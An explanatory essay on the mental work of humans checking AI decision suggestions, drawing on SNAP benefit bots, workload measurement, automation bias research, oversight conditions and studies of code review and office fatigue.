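# Human supervision of AI decision suggestions: the mental work of checking, and when oversight is real

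## What supervising an AI's decision suggestions involves

Many organisations use software that proposes a decision and leaves a person to approve it. Hospitals do this with diagnoses, banks with loans and welfare agencies with claims. A suggestion here is any decision, score, classification or proposed action that a system presents to a person before it takes effect. The supervisor (engineers usually say "operator") is the person who must check the suggestion and can accept, change or reject it. Changing or rejecting it is an override. Most of the basic ideas come from early research, much of it on aircraft and process plants. The practice is now spreading through public administration. American states increasingly use AI to reduce caseloads in their safety-net programmes, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net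 programs* (2026).

### A benefits renewal, from application to signature

In Georgia, a software bot does the first part of the work when households renew their eligibility for food benefits under the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to state agencies, the bot handles only applications that come with electronic documents for everything the household reports. It fills in the fields of the state's eligibility system, compares the application with what the system already holds, and flags each mismatch. A merit worker (a civil servant from the state's merit system), not the bot, reviews the case and recertifies the household.

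Suppose an application repeats last year's wage, but the attached pay slip shows a lower one. The application matches the file, so comparing the two raises no flag, and the case looks complete when it reaches the worker. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong output that triggers no warning. The worker can catch it only by opening the pay slip and checking it against the form, which is much of the work the bot was meant to save. Checking whether a suggestion is right can take almost as much time and mental effort as deciding without help.

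Georgia's bot follows fixed rules. Michigan uses a "case reader" for food-benefit applications that runs on Google Vertex AI, a platform for generative AI and machine learning, as Michigan Advance reported. Workers in both states are in much the same position, though someone can read the rules of a rule-based bot. Michigan's earlier automated review of unemployment cases, which began in 2013, led to lawsuits and to settlements for people the state had wrongfully accused.

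### Three arrangements

A good way to tell supervision arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

When a person decides with advice, nothing happens until they gather the facts, treat the system's output as one input among several, and make a decision. When a person approves each output, as in Georgia, the case waits for a signature, but the system has already produced a decision and signing is the easiest thing to do. When a person watches and can step in, the system's decision takes effect unless they do. Autopilots and self-driving cars work this way. Illinois comes close with SNAP, where a bot processes periodic reports that show no change, and staff receive a task only when a report is incomplete or indicates a change.

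Other authors classify supervision differently. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) distinguish reviewing a finished output, which the person keeps or changes, from using the output as a tool. They add a form in which the person supplies input and the AI makes the final decision. They acknowledge that existing research does not show which technique suits benefits work. Hallsworth recalls in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied undersea vehicles in the late 1970s, distinguished ten levels of control.

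People who formally make the final decision may still defer to the AI. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that forecast whether a suspect would reoffend. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the forecast, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that a decision someone accepts mainly because a machine produced it is in effect automated.

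### Measuring the load

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on attention and working memory. Researchers who measure it more often use the term "mental workload", and they disagree on how to define it. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found 68 definitions and object to the habit of treating the two terms as synonyms.

The dominant instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on 16 experiments that ran from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed, each from 0 to 100 in steps of five. In the original procedure they also go through all 15 possible pairs of these scales and pick the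 member of each pair that matters more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight (*w*), from 0 to 5, and with *r* as the rating the overall score is

(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

A reviewer might give 70 for mental demand, 60 for time pressure, 55 for effort, 40 for frustration, 30 for performance (where low is good) and 5 for physical demand, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is about 58. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which gives 43 for the same answers. Hart's *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006) covers 29 studies that compared the two versions. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in still others.

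A single workload rating after the event does not separate the peak load from the average or from the total built up over a shift, all of which matter to a supervisor. An afternoon of easy files with one very hard one may score like an afternoon of steady strain. The scale is also not linear, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more load than 60, and there is no agreed threshold for excessive load. Ratings are a poor guide to performance too. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, list ten performance results on demanding tasks, and higher overall workload went with worse performance in only four. Hart adds that a watching task that looks undemanding can carry a very high workload because it is boring.

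Time on task is simpler to record and has a true zero, but it doesn't measure how hard the reviewer is thinking. A reviewer who spends four minutes on a file may be thinking hard or just staring at the screen, and a ten-second approval may mean that the case was easy or that the reviewer didn't check it at all.

A third method gives people a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds, and treats slow responses as a sign that the main task leaves little spare capacity. This can detect strain that people hide by trying harder. But it can miss load, because attention seems to draw on several partly separate resources. Listening for a tone may hardly interfere with reading a case file, even if the file is hard.

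Different measures of cognitive load often disagree. In one of the studies that Matthews and colleagues review, people's ratings and the readings from five kinds of physiological sensor were largely independent of one another. A claim that an AI aid reduces cognitive load is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured it.

### Bainbridge's "impossible task"

Effort does not help if the supervisor cannot do the checking at all. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants with examples from flight decks. It describes a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. They must also monitor the automatic system, even though it was installed because it does the job better than they do.

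Bainbridge saw two difficulties with this. First, the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or displays in a batch process, where variables must follow a set path over time. The second difficulty is more fundamental. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more dimensions and more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at a higher level, whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the problem, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either, which is why Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task".

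The point about speed applies to fully specified decisions that a system makes faster than a person can follow while the plant or aircraft is running. It does not apply to a benefits renewal that can wait a few hours. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Where operators must monitor the details, she wanted the computer to make decisions using methods and at a speed they could follow, even if that made it somewhat less technically efficient.

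The point about competence does apply to unhurried work. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux restate it in *Human oversight of AI*, published in In-Mind, with an imaginary hospital tool that is right in 90% of cases and is supervised by doctors who are right in 80%. The example raises the question of how the doctors could know when the tool is wrong.

If a tool is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, a doctor is right in 80, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 72 cases, only the tool in 18, only the doctor in 8, and neither in 2. They disagree in 26 cases, and the tool is right in 18 of those. A doctor who overrides the tool at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%, and one who never overrides it leaves accuracy at 90%. A doctor who overrode it only in the 8 cases where the doctor is right would reach 98%. Picking out those cases takes information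 the tool lacks, such as a symptom missing from the record, but the doctor need not be the better diagnostician overall. Georgia's merit worker has such information in the pay slip, which the bot's comparison, as the agency describes it, leaves out.

### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

People who have the means to check a system's suggestions may not use them. Automation complacency is monitoring a system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias is relying on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of one's own search and judgement. A benefits worker who stops opening pay slips after a year of files without errors has become complacent. A worker who opens the slip, sees that it contradicts the form and certifies the case anyway, assuming the system is right, shows automation bias.

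Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) noted that the two had usually been considered separately and proposed a single account based on attention. They found complacency when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. Under their definition, missing an event that the system failed to announce is complacency, though others would call it bias.

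The errors fall into two types. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no message. For example, three gauges might go into the red together without a prompt to press the reset button. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the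 aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times out of six.

Blind faith does not explain this very well, since the students underestimated the aid's reliability (about 81%, against a true 94%). The aid made its own failures much harder to catch, but students who had it still gave more correct responses overall (88.67 out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided group). Both groups rated the task's difficulty and effort about the same. The participants were undergraduates using a simple simulation, and trained pilots might behave differently.

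### What counts as meaningful oversight

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Oversight is "meaningful" when that involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality or symbolic gesture. The person must be able to monitor the system in substance. Oversight is "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. A signature on the file is weak evidence of either. The two definitions overlap a good deal, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the words as synonyms.

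Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They set out four conditions a person must meet to achieve this. The EDPS adopts these conditions, which also bear on the legal duty of oversight in the EU's AI Act.

The supervisor needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, that may be a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, the ability to disregard the ranking may be enough. A stop button that does not work is a pseudo-option, because pressing it changes nothing. Some advisers in Poland's employment offices had something close to a pseudo-option between 2014 and 2019. They could formally override a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, but their local managers discouraged or prohibited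 overrides.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect. In the benefits case, the supervisor needs the pay slip and enough familiarity with the rules to see why the figure matters.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion can destroy this ability, and so can a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The EDPS calls the condition agency and defines it as the ability to override the system when appropriate. This definition is close to causal power and leaves out attention, which seems a loss because complacency wears attention down.

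Finally, the supervisor must have fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019 based on mismatches in income data, did not meet this condition. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Employers have some influence over intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, though it cannot keep out people with bad ones.

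Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, it makes less sense to blame someone who lacks one of them. People in that position seem to sense this. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

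All four conditions can be met to varying degrees. A merit worker with ten minutes for each file has better epistemic access than one with two minutes, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how fully each condition must be met in a given setting.

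## Why checking a suggestion can cost as much as deciding

How long a merit worker needs for a file depends on what a proper check involves. The worker has to gather the evidence, form a view of the case, work out what the system suggests and why, compare the two, and resolve any disagreement.

Gathering the evidence and forming a view take the same work as deciding without a suggestion. On the Georgia file, the worker opens the pay slip, turns the weekly wage into a monthly income and asks whether the household still qualifies, just as a worker without a bot would. The remaining steps are needed only because there is a suggestion, and resolving a disagreement can be the slowest of them. A lower wage on the pay slip may mean a pay cut or just one short week, and the worker may have to phone the household to find out.

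A checker who skips the repeated steps and only asks whether a suggestion looks reasonable can miss errors, because wrong outputs often look reasonable too. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that in scientific work, generation produces plausible outputs, and nobody can verify that they are reliable by inspecting the surface. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, starts from the worry that people accept fluent output. Its first step is to establish the answer independently. Later, the checker recomputes quantities from the inputs and locates the point where the AI's answer diverges.

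The work of checking a suggestion can outweigh the help it gives. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid lowered performance because the operator still worked out every decision and also had to check the computer's answer.

### The cost in minutes

Suppose an official takes 10 minutes to decide a case without help. With an AI system, the official spends 1 minute reading the suggestion and 8 minutes checking it. In a fifth of cases the official disagrees with the suggestion, and resolving the disagreement takes another 5 minutes. These figures are invented, and the table shows one way they could arise.

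| Step | Deciding unaided | Checking a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the evidence | 5 | 5 |
| Form a view | 2 | 2 |
| Read and understand the suggestion | 0 | 1 |
| Compare it with the view | 0 | 1 |
| Resolve disagreement | 0 | 1 (5 minutes in a fifth of cases) |
| Write up the decision | 3 | 0 (the system has done it) |
| Average total | 10 | 10 |

Full checking takes 1 + 8 + (0.2 × 5) = 10 minutes on average, the same as the official needed before. The system saves three minutes of writing up, but reading, comparing and settling disagreements add three minutes.

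Fewer disagreements would save little time. If the official disagreed in one case in twenty, the average would fall only to 9.25 minutes. Help with gathering evidence would save more. A screen that opened the right page of the right document might cut gathering from five minutes to one and the total to six. But the official would then depend on the system's choice of documents and might never learn of one that it left out.

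If the official reads every suggestion but checks only a random tenth of them, the average time per case falls to 1 + 0.1 × (8 + 1) = 1.9 minutes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and the official recognises every wrong one on checking it. Checking all 1,000 takes 10,000 minutes and catches all 50 errors, while checking a random tenth takes 1,900 minutes and catches about five. With these figures, an organisation can save time only by leaving some suggestions unchecked.

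A faster system does not raise this limit. An official with seven working hours can fully check 42 cases a day, whether the system produces 50 suggestions or 5,000. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery with AI, finds more generally that when verifying takes much more effort than generating, the capacity to verify sets the pace. Adding a second signature does not divide the work either. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* points out that each new reader has to reconstruct the reasoning, so two officials who both check properly spend about twice as much time as one.

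*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software development, turns this into a rule for designers. The time available for a decision must exceed the time needed by a competent reviewer, meaning someone who can do the task unaided. If there is too little time, the system should take the action by itself, within limits people have set beforehand, rather than queue it for human approval. That seems more honest than a queue nobody has time to check, although it gives up case-by-case supervision.

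### When checking is much cheaper than producing

Checking a suggestion saves little time if it takes eight minutes and deciding alone would take ten, but many checks are much quicker. For example, most people need a while to find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, but only a few seconds to confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051.

A machine-checked proof is easier to check than to find. Mathematicians may spend years finding a proof, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a program can check every step. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. Code with adequate tests is similar because running the tests takes almost no effort, but tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought of testing. A quotation is also quick to check, since the supervisor only has to open the source at the page and compare the words. Deciding whether the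 quotation is fair to its context takes longer.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, distinguishes "bounded" checks from "unbounded" ones. Overseeing the AI takes less effort than doing the work when a bounded check exists. An unbounded check requires the same full competence as the original task. One of the paper's examples is reading an ordinary written proof for errors, as opposed to checking a formal proof. The paper adds that ill-structured modelling, unfamiliar problems and research-level argument have no bounded check, and these are the tasks for which AI is most useful.

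How much work checking takes depends on what the supervisor can check against. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) calls this "reference information" and argues that verification works only as well as the reference does. For a quotation, the reference is the source text, and for a formal proof, it is the rules of logic. Once people have validated the standards, machines can do much of the checking by applying them.

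If a system puts a suspect's risk of reoffending at 70%, the supervisor has no document containing the correct figure to check it against. The outcome won't be known for months or years, and may never be known for someone in custody, who has little opportunity to offend. Even when it is known, one person's behaviour cannot show that 70% was wrong. The supervisor can check the inputs, such as the number of earlier convictions, but to check the score they have to assess the suspect themselves.

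In triage, too, a nurse checking the system's suggestion that a patient can safely wait has to examine the patient, which is the same work as doing the triage without the system. Judgements of character are even harder to check, because two careful assessors may disagree about whether an applicant is trustworthy without either having made an identifiable mistake.

Some checks within the same job can take much less effort than others. The EDPS gives the example of a system that classifies images, where confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an infraction. In a benefits renewal, a reviewer can read the wage on the pay slip but has to use judgement to assess a household's undocumented hardship.

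Some quick checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several from science. A reader can immediately discard a physical calculation that breaks a conservation law, but a calculation that obeys the law may still be wrong. A proposed genetic sequence may pass several quick checks and fail only on a longer scan.

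The experiments in that paper tested language models as checkers, and the results depended on the kind of check. In one task, models verified the reverse complement of a DNA sequence, which is made by swapping each letter for its partner and reading the result backwards. A model can check this position by position, and correctly rejecting a candidate answer had more effect on how the model then used it than in harder scientific tasks. With networks of electrical resistors, models that failed to reconstruct the solution made systematic errors in checking it, even when they worked at length. People may not behave as language models do, but anyone who checks a resistor network has to work out much of the answer.

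A supervisor who detects an error still lacks the right answer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and how far a machine can verify the result. An AI agent can handle a routine bug fix alone because tests show whether it worked. A standard report is no more original, but a person must review it, so the human effort grows with the amount of work. The hardest tasks, such as product strategy, are both new and hard to verify. The paper notes that even perfect verification would not remove the human effort in new work, since knowing whether an output is correct does not reveal the correct one. In the table above, that remaining effort falls under resolving disagreement.

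### What attention is worth

Supervisors usually decide case by case whether a closer look is worth the trouble, rather than following a fixed rule about how many cases to check. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, published in Management Science, model that decision using "rational inattention", an economic theory in which attention takes effort and people use only as much of it as is worth the effort.

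In the model, a person must accept or reject, and one of the two is right. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Before looking, the person believes that accepting is right with probability *m*. Looking reduces the uncertainty, and the person pays a price *k* for each unit removed. (The unit comes from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at even odds and zero at certainty.) The person can look into anything, in any depth, and chooses whatever gives the best accuracy after subtracting the cost. The overall probability of accepting is then

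*p* = *m* / (1 − e^(−1/*k*)) − (1 − *m*) / (e^(1/*k*) − 1),

where e is about 2.718. If the formula gives less than 0, the person rejects without inspecting. If it gives more than 1, the person accepts without inspecting. In between, the person inspects and decides according to what turns up. Setting *p* to 0 and to 1 gives the limits of this range: *m* must lie between 1 / (e^(1/*k*) + 1) and e^(1/*k*) / (e^(1/*k*) + 1).

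In a simplified example, an officer decides whether to refer benefit files for a fraud investigation, and one file in ten deserves it, so *m* is 0.10. If *k* is 0.5, a person inspects only when *m* is between about 0.12 and 0.88. Here the formula gives about −0.03, so the officer refers no files and does not open any. This takes no effort and is right nine times out of ten.

The officer now gets a machine like the one in the paper's main model, which is always accurate but covers only part of the evidence. A negative result rules out a referral, while a positive result, or flag, raises *m* to 0.5. Out of 1,000 files, the machine clears 800 and flags 200, of which 100 deserve a referral. Inspecting a file is worthwhile at even odds, so the officer looks into all 200. Given the effort inspection takes, the officer does best to stop looking when about 88% sure, and so gets roughly 176 files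 right, misses 12 that deserved a referral and wrongly refers 12 others. Without the machine, the officer missed 100 and wrongly referred nobody. Total errors fall from 100 to about 24, but the officer has 200 new inspections to do, and about a dozen people face an investigation by mistake.

A stronger signal can lead the officer to stop inspecting files. Suppose half of the files deserve a referral. Without a machine, the officer inspects all 1,000 and gets about 881 right. If a flag raises *m* to 0.95, the machine clears 474 files and flags 526, and the officer refers all 526. The officer now gets about 974 decisions right with no effort, which is a large improvement overall, but about 26 people are wrongly referred without anyone opening their files.

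Boyacı and colleagues prove that accurate machine input never lowers overall accuracy in their main model, though it can increase one type of error, such as wrongful referrals. It can also increase effort when people are most cognitively constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking, even though these are the people who most need relief.

The machine can reduce the effort of inspection for one officer and increase it for a busier one. Suppose one file in five deserves a referral, and a flag again raises the odds to even. Effort is measured on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. With *k* at 0.4, the machine reduces the officer's average effort per file from 0.093 to 0.068. With *k* at 0.6, for a busier officer, it increases the average from 0.038 to 0.061. Without the machine, the busier officer barely looks at the files, because each probably needs no action. The machine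 flags two files in five, and each flagged file is as likely as not to deserve a referral, so even a busy officer has reason to inspect it.

This machine supplies part of the evidence, which is closer to giving advice than to suggesting a decision. In a supplement, Boyacı and colleagues extend the model to machines that make mistakes, which brings it closer to supervision. If a machine is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and files start at even odds, the officer's *m* is 0.95 after a "yes" and 0.05 after a "no". Both values lie outside the range for inspection when *k* is 0.5, so the officer follows the machine every time. This would look like rubber-stamping, although the officer in the model is neither lazy nor biased. The decisions are 95% accurate, compared with 88% for the officer alone, but the supervision contributes nothing to that accuracy.

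As suggestions become more reliable, checking has to take less effort for anyone to do it. If *m* is 0.90, the person checks only when *k* is below about 0.46. This limit falls to 0.34 when *m* is 0.95 and to 0.22 when *m* is 0.99.

Higher stakes, by contrast, make checking more worthwhile. In the supplement, the two kinds of right decision can have different values. If correctly rejecting a bad case is worth twice as much as correctly accepting a good one, the upper limit at *k* = 0.5 rises from 0.88 to about 0.98. At 0.95, an officer who would have accepted without looking would now look. This only happens if the officer feels the loss from accepting a bad case, and one whose employer counts finished files may not.

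The result that accurate input never hurts accuracy assumes, generously, that people can choose any amount and kind of attention. Boyacı and colleagues show that the result can fail without this assumption. Suppose the only way to learn more is a test that is right 70% of the time and takes effort worth 10 percentage points of accuracy. At even odds, a person takes one test and is right 70% of the time. Now suppose an accurate machine, whose input takes no effort to use, raises the probability of one answer to 60% in five cases out of six and settles the question in the sixth. At 60%, the test is no longer worth taking, because its 70% accuracy minus the 10 points of effort is also 60%. The person therefore decides without it, and average accuracy falls from 70% to (5/6 × 60%) + (1/6 × 100%), or about 67%.

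Boyacı and colleagues don't find a model with that result credible, and they give this as a reason to prefer their own. The model they reject may be more realistic for case work, because some checks can't be done in part. A benefits worker, for example, either phones the employer or doesn't.

### Small differences in skill

Boyacı's decision maker has no option of handing the job over, and in practice workers often do. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much of the work to delegate to an AI and how much effort to put into verifying it. If the AI's own running cost is negligible, a delegated task costs the worker

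*v* + (1 − *a*) × *f* × *w*,

where *v* is the cost of verifying, *a* the probability that the AI is right, *f* the share of its errors that the worker detects and *w* the cost of doing the task by hand. The second term is there because a worker who finds an error must redo the task. Detection gets harder as it goes deeper. Early checks catch the glaring errors, while later ones may require an independent recalculation, an outside source or an expert's opinion.

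The worker in this model delegates either everything or nothing, and a slight difference in skill at detecting errors can change that choice. In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. For a quick worker, the effort of doing a task by hand counts as a loss of 1. Below a skill of about 0.35 on the model's scale, this worker does everything by hand. Just above it, the worker delegates everything and checks hard enough to catch roughly 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to about 74%, which the worker accepts for the effort saved. The organisation ends up slightly worse off because it loses more from failures and gives the worker's effort less weight.

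Slower workers fare worse in the same settings. A worker who needs 2.5 units of effort to do a task delegates everything regardless of skill, and doesn't check at all if their skill is below about 0.18. The success rate drops from 75% to 65%. These numbers come from assumed values, not observed workers, and real people rarely change their behavior so sharply at a threshold. But the model helps explain why two colleagues with the same tool and similar training might supervise it very differently. It also helps explain why Huang and colleagues think that once AI does the first draft, a worker's value depends more on the ability to verify than on speed at the task.

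### Can supervisors check only the cases that need it?

An obvious objection to these calculations is that reviewers don't have to check everything. Experienced reviewers have a sense of which files are likely to be problematic, and by focusing on those, they can get most of the protection for a fraction of the work.

The earlier example shows how strong this reply is. Of 1,000 suggestions, 50 are wrong, and the official again checks a tenth. This time the official chooses the hundred cases using some sign that they may be wrong, and they include 40 of the 50 errors. Disagreements are more common among these cases, at about one in two, so the work takes 1,000 minutes of reading, 800 of checking and 250 of resolving, or 2.05 minutes a case. This is barely more time than checking a random tenth takes, and the official catches 40 errors instead of five.

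A warning sign saves the worker effort only if it tends to appear when the suggestion is wrong and takes much less work to spot than the full check. Silent errors are difficult because they give no such sign. In the Georgia file, the only sign of trouble is inside the pay slip, which the worker is trying to avoid opening.

Systems could flag their own doubtful cases. The EDPS wants an automated welfare system to alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with declared income, but warns against assuming that systems do this. Many cannot reliably assess their own limits, and a system that registers high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case on. How well such referral works depends partly on how the organisation arranges its reviews.

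Supervisors' own instincts about what to check are not obviously better. Huang and colleagues cite research in which workers relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. Other work they cite found that scrutiny weakens under cognitive load, complexity and time pressure. People who behave this way are choosing the wrong cases to check. *Ascertaining Learning* adds that knowing when something needs verifying is a skill, and that people who hand whole tasks to an AI do not develop it. An official who dealt with renewals by hand for ten years may therefore be better at judging what to check than a recruit who has only ever approved the bot's output.

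Better tools for finding errors do not fully solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

Some evidence supports dividing decisions between a person and an AI when the system's design sets the division. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a large 2025 study in which an AI narrowed a person's options to a shortlist with a known chance of containing the right answer. The person and the AI together did better than either alone. People didn't have to guess when to defer to the AI, because the design fixed how much was left to their judgement.

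Officials can more easily choose which suggestions to check by their stakes than by how likely they are to be wrong. An official may not know which suggestions are wrong but still know that one would stop a family's food benefits and another would correct the spelling of a street. Checking all the high-stakes suggestions and few of the minor ones is sensible even if errors are spread evenly. This saves little work where most decisions are serious, as in a court or an emergency department.

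Finding out whether a sign works also takes time. In the example, ten errors remain among the 900 unchecked cases. An organisation that looks only at the selected hundred will never see them, and may conclude that the sign catches every error. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten, the official would have to check about 230 of the 900 at random. That would take about 2,000 minutes and roughly double the total to about 4.1 minutes a case, which is still well under half the time needed to check everything. An organisation would not need to do this for every batch.

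## How much work supervision adds or saves in practice

The minutes in those examples were invented, but researchers have measured the work of supervision in offices, software projects and hospitals, and found both added load and large savings. Office workers who monitor AI tools closely report more fatigue. Radiologists in a Swedish trial made 44% fewer readings with AI and found more cancers.

### Fatigue among office workers

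*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026, Harvard Business Review) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. People whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue, 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026, Fortune).

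The survey also asked whether people had ever had mental fatigue from excessive "use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools", and 14% of AI users said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). That question covers much more than supervision. The researchers quote a finance director who had worn themselves out going back and forth with an AI over ideas and data, which is closer to collaborative writing than to approving suggestions.

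Because a cross-sectional survey like this one questions each person once, it can show that heavy oversight and fatigue go together across many kinds of job, but not that one causes the other. A demanding job may bring both, and a worker who is already exhausted may find the same amount of monitoring heavier. The survey also compares people who supervise AI a lot with people who supervise it less, so it can't show whether checking is more tiring than deciding unaided. To find that out, an employer would have to compare the same work with and without the AI, ideally assigning the AI to workers at random.

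In the same survey, workers who used AI for routine and repetitive tasks reported less burnout, though not less mental fatigue, according to a summary by the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources.

Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, followed a US technology firm of 200 people for eight months. According to Rogelberg, they concluded that AI intensified work instead of freeing up time, because employees processed more information and let work spread into the rest of their day. The study covers only one firm, but it suggests that a tool can save effort on each task and still leave people with more to do.

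### Load that people do not notice

Questionnaires may miss some of the load. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used the second-task method on 20 computer science students. Each student read six short pieces of Java code, three of them with access to Google's Gemini chatbot, and then answered four questions about each piece without the chatbot. Every few seconds a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed, and the student pressed a button.

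With the chatbot available, students took 11.2% longer to respond to the buzz, a sign that they had less attention to spare. The researchers excluded periods when students were typing, since including them would have exaggerated the effect. But students' workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index did not differ significantly, and they understood the code about equally well (3.22 correct answers out of four with the chatbot, 3.23 without).

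The gap was 12.7% while the students read and 6.9% while they answered questions without the chatbot. Some may have read the explanation instead of the code and then had to catch up. About a quarter of the students described working that way.

The participants were students seeking help with reading code, and they had no decisions to approve. The code was also easy enough that many scored full marks, which left little room for the chatbot to help. Still, the experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025) reviewed 39 studies. Six used the NASA questionnaire, with mixed results, and none used physiological sensors.

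### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which waits until someone accepts and merges it. Pull requests are well suited to measuring how long supervision takes, since AI agents now submit many of them.

Believing that an AI wrote the code can slow a reviewer down. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) to the viewing time for one 25-line passage, but made almost no difference for very short passages.

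Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length as before, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read it no more closely. The researchers had put faults in the files but did not score who found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra seconds helped participants find more. The code was written by humans, so the result isolates the effect of the label. AI-written code might take more or less time to review.

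Records from real projects are harder to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests spend less time in review than people's and receive less commentary, even per line changed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests were merged faster, but they received more comments, and the differences were negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when an AI had generated the code.

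None of these figures measures attention, and the time before a merge includes hours when the request sits in a queue. There is some evidence that the quicker merges reflect lighter checking. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the request's author was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of agents' requests, against 21.5% of people's. If the agent is seen as a tool, the author is reviewing their own work, so agents' requests get less independent review. But if the agent is seen as the real author, the person who started it is a second reviewer.

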